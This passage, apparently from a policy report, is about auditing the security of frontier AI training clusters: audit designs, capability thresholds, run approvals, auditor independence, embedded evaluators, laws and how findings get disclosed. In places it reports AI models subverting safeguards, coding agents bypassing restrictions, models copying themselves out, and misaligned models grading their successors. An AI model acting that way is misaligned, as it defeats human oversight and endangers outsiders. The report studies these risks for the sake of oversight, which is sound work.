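Only the results on the building and the staff can be reused for the reinforcement learning run without any further work. The building and the staff are slow and expensive to change and slow to audit, so reusing these results saves the auditor a good deal of time. None of the seven results can be reused in full for the two-site run.

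A new run can occasionally strengthen an old result. If the October model takes up six terabytes instead of the old model's two, a thief limited to 250 kilobits per second would need over six years to copy it. The longer copying time helps only if the limit still covers every route out, and the link between the buildings makes that doubtful.

The risk register needs the same treatment.

| Register entry in January | When reinforcement learning starts | When training spreads to two sites |
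|---|---|---|
| A state could steal the weights (open) | Rescore if the model is worth more | Rescore, since the model is more valuable and has two homes |
| A model could attack outsiders through the package service (closed, because no model takes actions) | Reopen | Rescore for a more capable model, and end any earlier acceptance |
| Someone could tamper with the training data (open) | Reword to include the practice tasks and the programs that score them | Keep, and add the new site's storage |
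| Some firmware is out of date (accepted until pretraining ends) | The acceptance lapses, so update before starting | Check the new site's firmware |
| Someone could intercept traffic between sites (no entry) | No entry | Open |

The entry on the package service shows why the operator should record the reason for closing a risk. If it said only "Closed" instead of "Closed, no model takes actions", readers would assume that somebody had dealt with the problem, and they wouldn't know to reopen the risk when a new run involves a model that takes actions.

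The firmware entry matters because the operator can restart servers between runs without interrupting training. An auditor could therefore ask for a list of every risk the operator had accepted "until the run ends" and what happened to each one.

### Tying security to what the model can do

The October model needs stronger protection mainly because it is more capable. Several developers have policies under which a dangerous result in a capability evaluation triggers stricter safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The policies it compares also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate.

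OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the High threshold. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The Critical threshold therefore matters more to the auditor of a training cluster. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment.

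OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties in California and the European Union, mainly covers models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so it contains little about models still in training. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if post-training changes what a model can do. OpenAI went from its first High rating in cybersecurity to a possible Critical one in six months, so a six-monthly review without the post-training trigger could have missed everything in between.

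Anthropic relies less on detecting when a model crosses a threshold. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026 and, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, applies one tier of protection, ASL-3, to all Anthropic's models. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, and its chief executive, board and other senior figures can veto large advances in capability. It recommends that the industry reach RAND's SL4 and defend against insiders as senior as the chief executive. A uniform minimum helps auditors because a model keeps that protection even if an evaluation result is wrong. However, thezvi objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so its central principle is trust. An auditor who used the policy as a criterion would have to record its version and date.

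Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds, which should give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Under the framework, as quoted in the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the response plan goes to internal governance bodies for review and approval once a model reaches an alert threshold. The early warning gives the operator time to strengthen security if the threshold is low enough and the review is quick.

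### When capability rises during the run

All of these policies depend on knowing how capable the model is, and training is meant to make it more capable. A cluster's security could be adequate when a run starts but too weak for the model two months later, even if no server has changed.

The first version of OpenAI's framework required evaluations at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from that time. Effective compute is the amount of computing used, adjusted for improvements in how well developers use it. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defended the short interval. It cited research in which one capability, learning from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and argued that the risks could change over a threefold increase or less.

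But doublings get further apart as a run goes on. A pretraining run that uses computing power at a steady rate for 90 days reaches a quarter of its total on day 22, half on day 45 and all of it on day 90. The evaluations fall on those days, so nobody has to test the model between day 45 and day 90, when it is most capable. If developers tested at every fourfold increase, the last gap would run from day 22 to day 90.

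Reinforcement learning fits a schedule based on compute doublings even less well. If pretraining used 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning adds 50, the total rises by half and doesn't reach the next doubling. Yet the added training may teach the model to break into computers. A good estimate of effective compute would account for this, but it requires knowing how much the training helped, which is what the evaluation was meant to measure.

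In November 2026, the News article *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported a proposal for common capability thresholds across the industry. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Missing those improvements is a serious limitation for setting thresholds, because developers widely use reinforcement learning to improve such reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

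Testing on a fixed calendar would at least limit the delay. If the operator evaluates the model every 30 days and results take two weeks, the model can be past a threshold for up to 44 days before anyone knows, and during that time the cluster would be below its required standard.

It is safer to start each run with the security that the operator expects the model to need at the end, plus a margin for error. An auditor can check whether that forecast is reasonable by comparing the operator's forecasts for earlier models with what those models could do. Two consecutive forecasts that were too low would justify a larger margin.

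If an operator discovers late that a model has crossed the threshold, it also has to find and secure older copies. Suppose the operator learns on day 80 that the model crossed the threshold around day 50. Checkpoints from days 50 to 80 may be in ordinary storage, and other copies may be in backups. The auditor has to ask where all of them are, because moving only the current model to a more secure environment would leave behind earlier copies that are nearly as dangerous.

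### Holding a run and approving a restart

OpenAI faced this problem in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under new controls, and others needed further changes first.

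OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company's largest planned frontier run was still on hold. OpenAI was first gathering evidence from smaller training runs and evaluations. It started the large run on 28 August.

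It is sensible to approve a large run based on smaller ones, since a failure at small scale usually does less harm. But the smaller runs may not reveal a capability that the model acquires only late in the large run. An auditor would also want to see the record of each restart. OpenAI's August statement describes the new requirements in general terms but doesn't identify who approved each workload or what evidence they saw.

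The 11-day halt in September was broader. According to A News, OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of the halt as a reason for common standards, since a company that stops alone can lose ground to rivals that don't. The argument serves OpenAI's interests, but it is hard to dismiss, because a rule that requires approval before restarting is much easier to follow when competitors have the same rule.

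On 28 September, during that halt, OpenAI proposed a more regular procedure. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system in a given context and notes their history in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which includes training and fine-tuning.

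A safety case for deployment concerns a finished model that can be tested at length. A safety case for training has to be made before the model exists, so developers must argue about what the model might become, or argue that the cluster would remain safe across a wide range of possibilities. OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star" and accepts that developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

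The proposed approval procedure gives several senior people a veto. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The executives responsible for the run would also be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and the company would consider both in their performance reviews. Developers should be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating training data or grading other models. This tracing is important for audits of later runs because, if a misaligned model graded the practice answers for its successor, the problem could pass into the new run even though the operator had deleted the old weights.

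In his post on GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi lists further elements of the proposal, including written dissents, audits and a statement of the remaining risk. He considers the plan far better than current practice, but would also give the board and technical staff vetoes, so that the power to stop a run doesn't rest with one level of management. He also wants a model's attempt at a forbidden act to count as an incident even if a barrier stopped it. That change would be valuable to auditors, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model and could trigger a new assessment before any harm occurs.

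The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposed guidelines cover reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. In the example cluster, they would require a safety case for the May run but not for the January pretraining run, even though its weights are also worth stealing.

The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November take place between stages and involve the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. OpenAI also says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepts that this slows releases. The reviews are a natural point for an auditor to examine because each leaves a dated record of a decision. They cannot catch a change during a stage, so each approval also needs conditions that would end it early. For the May run, these might be a capability result above the forecast,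 a new connection to the sandboxes, or any contact between the model and an outside computer.

A safety case and an audit can support each other. In the safety case for the May run, the developer might claim that no sandbox can reach the internet, citing the auditor's network test and assuming that the package service has not changed since. If engineers replace the service in June, the auditor needs to repeat only that test instead of the whole audit.

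### Three designs for an adaptive audit

An audit can keep up with training runs in several ways, which differ in what they cost and what they overlook.

| Design | Cost | Delay to training | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly baseline, with a partial audit after each significant change | One full audit and a few smaller ones | None for changes that the operator classes as minor | Changes that the operator misclassifies, and many small changes that add up |
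| Approval of every run | Preparation and review for each run | Days or weeks, unless the review overlaps with the previous run | Changes after approval, including a rise in capability |
| Continuous automated checks | High at first, then low for each check | Almost none | Anything a machine cannot read, and settings that are correct but no longer suitable |

The baseline with triggers is closest to existing practice, and most auditors could start using it quickly. How well it works depends on who decides whether a change is significant. An operator who wants to start a run soon has a reason to call the change minor. An auditor can reduce this problem by agreeing on the triggers in advance and then comparing the operator's list of significant changes with the scheduler's record of jobs. Any run with new permissions, services or locations should appear in both.

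Small changes are harder to assess because they can create a risk in combination. Suppose the operator makes 40 changes between January and May, each correctly classed as minor. One gives the sandboxes access to a results store, and another, eight weeks later, gives the results store access to the office network. Together they create a route from the sandboxes to the office network that nobody approved. A partial audit every quarter, regardless of what the operator has reported, would limit how long such a route could stay open.

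If every run needs approval, someone has to check whether the old evidence still applies. The cost depends heavily on when the operator submits its case. If the example cluster starts seven runs a year and sits idle for three days before each, the waiting costs 50.4 million dollars a year at the assumed 2.4 million dollars a day. The operator can avoid most of this cost by submitting the case for the next run while the current one is finishing. But then the evidence predates the final days of the current run, when the most capable model so far may do something unexpected.

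FedRAMP's experience is an argument against requiring approval for every run. It dropped its requirement that suppliers ask permission partly because this discouraged them from improving the same service for everyone. Frequent approvals can also become automatic, since a committee that has approved 20 similar runs will probably read the twenty-first case less carefully.

A government customer notified of a risky change to a cloud service can object, take precautions or leave. Outsiders whose computers a model might attack get no notice and have no contract to cancel. Advance approval is therefore much easier to justify for a training run that could harm them than for a change to a cloud database.

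Continuous checks are most appealing when runs follow one another quickly. GovDataHosting's *FedRAMP 20x and New Certification Classes* contrasts a yearly cycle with constant automated validation of the live system. The company sells hosting to suppliers that need certification, so it has a commercial interest in the change. On the example cluster, software could check firmware, permissions and outbound routes every day, even during a run. But it could not detect whether engineers share a security key, or predict whether a sandbox that contained the May model will contain the October one.

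The designs therefore work best together. The auditor would examine buildings, staff and suppliers once a year, and automated checks would cover settings between visits. A run would need approval only if it met an agreed condition, such as the first use of code execution, a new site, or a forecast that the model will reach a higher capability threshold. In the example, the May and October runs would both need approval, while a second pretraining run of similar size on the same data would not. Outside assessment of single runs also appears feasible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

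A recent failure should also trigger an independent check. FedRAMP normally lets suppliers classify their own changes, but it can require a supplier under a formal corrective action plan to delay significant changes or get them approved in advance. A similar rule for training clusters would let careful operators start ordinary runs on their own judgement, but an operator whose last run had reached outsiders' computers would lose that freedom until someone independent had tested the repairs.

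## Who audits, who requires it and who sees the result

Requiring an independent auditor to test an operator's repairs achieves little if the operator chooses and pays the auditor and decides what they may publish. Four kinds of auditor could examine a training cluster, and each depends on the operator in a different way.

| Auditor | Who appoints them | Who pays | Who grants access | Who receives the full report |
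|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company, under its board | The company | The board, in principle without limits | The board |
| Hired outside auditor | The company | The company | The company, by contract | Management, and often customers who promise secrecy |
| Government assessor | A government | Taxpayers | The company, where the agreement is voluntary | The government, and usually the company |
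| Embedded evaluator | The company, so far | Varies, since some refuse company money | The company | The company, with an edited version for the public |

Internal auditors report to the board, so the head of research infrastructure can't suppress their findings. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that internal auditors are meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information, which few outsiders will get. A company can run the function itself, combine a chief audit executive with outside specialists, or outsource all of it. Using in-house staff exposes less confidential information outside the company, but their independence is easier to doubt, especially where a founder dominates the company. On the example cluster of 50,000 accelerators, an internal auditor could easily retest the two-person rule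 every time the approval software changed, but would find it harder to tell the board that the chief executive had restarted a run too early.

Gomez and colleagues class weight protection, access controls, logging and incident response as "system-level" matters, and they think traditional IT and security audit skills transfer well to them. Cluster audits should therefore be easier to staff than tests of a model's behaviour, which need much scarcer specialists.

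An outside auditor, such as the accounting firm behind a SOC 2 report, could lose its licence and reputation over a bad audit, but the company it audits can hire a different firm the next year. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want compulsory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

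Government assessors don't depend on the company for money, but they have mostly needed its permission to test. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, but this work didn't cover the cluster that trained the model. Assessors who have permission may also not have enough time. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI was unable to verify that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that they did.

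An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, ideally with access close to an employee's. The arrangement is new, and much of the argument in late 2026 has been about how closely that access must match an employee's.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Each level describes an audit of a whole company, and includes all the access of the level before it and adds more.

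| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | When it would be feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; limited internal information about that system; written statements about training | Tests for dangerous capabilities, reads documents and interviews key staff about who reports to whom | Already |
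| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; samples of training logs; records of how the company allocates computing power; some training data; past incidents and governance decisions | Repeats some of the company's own tests, attacks the safeguards at length, checks that the audited model is the one in use, and interviews staff across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
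| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years | The full inner workings of all models; all training data; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; safety and security messages between staff; any system, process or decision | Monitors models and computing use continuously, looks for undisclosed training, and reviews major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
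| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; model weights and configurations; full access for several independently selected teams | Inspects buildings at short notice, verifies hardware and destroys samples of it to look for tampering, offers rewards to whistleblowers, and attacks the verification tools themselves | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

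Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should start at AAL-1 and leading companies should soon reach AAL-2. Audits at these two levels can catch honest errors but are less likely to catch fraud.

AAL-1 is nearly useless for auditing a cluster, because the auditor would learn how the finished model behaves but would have only a signed statement about the system that trained it. An ordinary SOC 2 examination that covered the example cluster would at least sample its exports. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public interface well while leaving its training infrastructure and weight storage comparatively exposed, and that an audit of the interface would miss this weakness. They add that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

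AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would see much of the evidence that earlier sections relied on, such as past incidents and training logs. The records of computing power are useful too. If the example cluster's scheduler accounts for only 46,000 of its 50,000 accelerators, the operator should be able to explain what the other 4,000 are doing. If it can't, it may not know which training runs it needs to protect.

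### What the embedded evaluators examine

In September 2026, Anthropic promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study the safety of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms.

| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
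| Apollo Research | Whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether tests or internal use show them doing it, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
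| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second, broader assessment of monitoring once both sides agree its scope | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

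None of these four assessments is a security audit of a training cluster. Apollo and METR may well find evidence relevant to containment, since a model that tries to get around its safeguards is an insider threat. METR's work on monitoring comes closest to such an audit. But an assessor could complete all four without learning whether one administrator alone can copy the weights, whether the server firmware is genuine, or whether the repairs to the package service still work. According to thezvi, the assessments also don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

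Embedded assessments need not be this narrow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends that they cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment. It proposes continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI seemed to want something similar in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's priorities included authorised tests of how agents interact with access controls, sandboxing and detection.

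An earlier pilot review, which found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, came much closer to a security audit. METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher in the company from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. This result from two people in three weeks suggests that embedded evaluators could do useful work on infrastructure if a company asked them to.

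The critics' main complaint is about access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

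OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. ITPro quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive. It includes source code, model checkpoints, monitoring systems and training data, which is much more than an outside tester usually gets.

The restrictions matter more for a security audit than for a study of a model's reasoning in a training run, where transcripts are probably more useful than gossip. A security auditor has a much greater need for unplanned conversations. In the earlier example, an engineer happened to mention that the night shift shared a security key. Under Apollo's terms, that engineer might have to say so with OpenAI's knowledge. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms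 it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Without OpenAI's confirmation, an auditor who had heard about the key would have to find proof in the logs and staff leave records before publishing the finding. Checking these records is good practice anyway, but the auditor can only do it if the agreement gives access to them.

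### Commercial ties

Anthropic announced its first embedded partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a separate business relationship.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), objects to arrangements of this kind without naming Accenture. More than 100 people signed it, including staff of METR and Transluce. The letter calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have access equal to that of highly privileged employees. It also calls for protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering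 report.

NPR asked both companies about the conflict of interest. Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture referred to press releases that did not mention it. In their defence, Accenture has many ordinary security specialists, which the small research groups lack, and a consulting firm can separate the team that evaluates from the team that sells. Accounting firms made the same argument for decades. After the Enron scandal, US law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, because a firm that expects to earn more from advice than from the audit has a reason to avoid offending the client. Anthropic and Accenture could answer part of the objection by publishing how much each contract is worth.

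Auditors can have ties to AI companies besides payment. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of the people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, which seems a fair description because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience.

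The evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and includes questions about conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has many gaps. On his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns them but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, and it lets their donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that the standard cannot address evaluators' hope of being invited back.

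That last gap, the evaluator's dependence on the company for future access, seems the most serious because better disclosure wouldn't remove it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has sections on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address jobs and shares, but the company can still choose next year's assessors. A rule that fixed the auditor's term in advance, or had a regulator choose the auditor from a list, would do more to reduce that dependence.

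Critics of strict conflict-of-interest rules reply that the rules would leave no suitable auditors. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers. That is hard to dispute for research on misaligned models, but it is a weak reason to accept a conflict of interest in a cluster audit. Much of the work in a cluster audit is checking firewalls, firmware and approval logs, and many people who can do that have never worked for an AI company.

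### What the law requires

A law can require an audit of a company's cluster, an audit of whether the company follows its own published framework, or only disclosure. Two of the measures below, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require disclosure but not an audit.

| Measure | What it provides for | Audit of the cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Only as far as the audit criteria include the cluster |
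| California SB 53 | A published framework that the company must follow, and reports of certain incidents | No audit; disclosure |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Voluntary certification by private bodies that the state designates | No |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | Registration and conduct rules for AI auditors | No; it regulates auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | A published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No audit; disclosure |
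| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, security commitment | Protection of models and their physical infrastructure against attackers that the company names | A security commitment that includes testing, but no fixed yearly audit |

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This covers the training cluster, but the law sets no level of security. The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but a company that barely uses them can comply by saying so. Legislators removed a requirement for yearly outside audits that was in an earlier draft.

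SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents covers the theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A government could copy the example cluster's most valuable checkpoint, and the operator might not have to report it as a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of the 15 days California normally allows. Like California's law, it doesn't require an outside audit.

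California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with auditors and certifiers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers that volunteered for certification would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. Neither bill would have required developers to have their training clusters audited. If another law created that duty, AB 1405 would help keep unqualified firms out of the market.

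Illinois' SB 315 is the only one of these measures that provides for yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028. How much they reveal about a cluster will depend on the standard the auditor must apply. If that standard is the company's own framework, the company has written its own audit criteria. An auditor could find that OpenAI complied fully with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to meet SB 53, and still have little to report on the networks where models train. Such audits also give developers a reason to promise less, because one that commits to "appropriate controls on access to weights" will pass easily, whereas one that commits to two-person approval on every route can fail.

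The European Union imposes the duty that most directly covers the training cluster. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories commit to specifying which attackers their protections are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and to adopting measures to match. The measures also cover attempts by a model to copy itself to outside systems. An appendix includes ways to check that the protections work, such as test attacks on networks and facilities, but signatories can substitute other measures that achieve the same objective.

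The Code also includes a broader commitment on assurance. Gomez and colleagues explain that a signatory must make someone responsible for assessing its risk controls and must report the results to its board. The signatory decides whether the assessor is an employee or an outsider.

### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR, it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. Because the pledge accepts either, a company could meet it by having an auditor examine its controls for a year or by having an evaluator question a model for a week.

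The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces embarrassment at most. It has already had some effect, since OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. thezvi is less generous, noting that the announcement cites the accord but omits Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. Both readings can be right, because the public pledge led to four assessments within seven weeks, but there was no agreed minimum, so the company decided what the pledge meant.

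A common standard would make such pledges easier to judge. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is still only a proposal, so auditors have no criteria from it to apply yet.

### Who gets to read the report

Anyone who reads a full security report learns how to attack the company. For the example cluster, the report would list the emergency account that skipped a second approval, the 90 servers with old firmware and the services that a sandbox can reach. A summary without these details is safe to publish, but outsiders cannot check whether it is fair.

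OpenAI's terms for evaluators have varied considerably. METR (2026) noted at the start of its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. After the pilot that summer, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and CNA reports that METR and Redwood were not free to disclose the redactions independently. Apollo's November terms are better. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

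This last right is useful because a reader who knows that an auditor removed a passage about outbound connections, and that the passage weakened the conclusion, can ask the company about it. Similarly, SB 53 allows a company to redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the company must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

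SOC 2 reports are usually restricted to readers such as customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, who can then see the tests and the exceptions. This works for a bank choosing a cloud provider, but it excludes people whose computers a model might attack during training, because they aren't the developer's customers. A restricted report is more likely to leak the more readers it has, which gives the auditor some reason to write it vaguely.

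A public audit opinion can include more information than companies tend to assume. For the two-person rule, it could state that the audit covered every electronic route out of storage from March to August, excluded physical disks, and found that one engineer gave both approvals on three of 40 exports. It could also state which attackers the auditor considered and that an independent tester confirmed the repair. Once the repair is in place, none of this helps an attacker much, because the opinion names no accounts or software.

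The main remaining difficulty is deciding when to publish findings. Constantin reports that OpenAI's principles give laboratories time to fix findings before publication, which is reasonable. Without a limit, though, a company could keep a finding secret by never fixing it. The security researchers who tested GPU-rental companies used a 90-day deadline, and an audit could do the same. After the deadline, the auditor would disclose that an unfixed finding exists and how severe it is, but not how to exploit it. AI Evaluator Forum similarly wants redactions to have a time limit and to protect only specified interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

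Under confidential filing, a regulator gets the full report and the public doesn't. Unlike a customer, the regulator can notice that three developers have the same flaw in the same supplier's equipment, or order a repair. Developers already file other sensitive material with public authorities. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and signatories of the European code give the EU's AI Office reports on their models. But confidential filing requires the public to trust the regulator's competence as well as the auditor's. The regulator's archive would also describe the unrepaired weaknesses of every frontier cluster, which would make it a very attractive target for attackers.

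The three forms can be combined. Brundage and colleagues propose full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summarised or redacted versions for everyone else. For a cluster, the most dangerous details could stay on the operator's premises, where the regulator's staff would read them. The auditor could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report on the day it is signed. If a court or legislature later obtained the report, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had rewritten it.

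### Should audits be compulsory?

The argument for requiring audits by law starts from the companies' bargaining power over evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and he wants the law to settle how extensive evaluations must be. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra and got four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. An evaluator that rejected such terms would lose its access, but if the law required audits, a company could not legally refuse one.

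Mandatory audits also remove a competitive disadvantage for careful developers. Without them, a developer that pays for a thorough audit and delays a training run to fix the problems it finds can lose ground to a rival that does neither. Mandatory audits would also protect outsiders, who can't switch to a safer supplier.

The most practical objection is that there aren't enough auditors. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted legislation on independent checks of AI companies, estimates that the evaluation field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Apollo's assessment alone takes 24 person-months. If a thorough cluster audit took twice that, each developer's audit would occupy four people full-time for a year, and 15 developers would need 60 people. That is a lot for a field of small research groups but not for the security industry as a whole, although people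 who can test a firewall would still need help judging what a model could do to it. The shortage is therefore a good argument against requiring yearly AAL-3 audits, but a weaker one against auditing access controls, firmware and logs.

If demand for audits outran the supply of qualified auditors, unqualified firms would fill the gap. Companies would buy the cheapest acceptable audit, and a weak certificate might do more harm than none because people would rely on it. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital rights group CDT, warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A company sued over an escaped model would point to its clean audit. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed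 companies.

Attackers can also reach developers through their auditors. A firm that audits five developers would hold notes on the defences of all five, and its laptops may be much easier to break into than the developers' clusters. According to CNA, AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals.

Operators can reduce this danger without giving up the audit. In the summer pilot, the researchers worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left its premises, and someone accompanied them on site. Gomez and colleagues discuss tiered access, clean rooms, and time and volume limits on access. An auditor of the example cluster never needs to hold the weights, because a dummy checkpoint tests the same controls. Any action the auditor takes on live weights should require a second person's approval, as an administrator's would.

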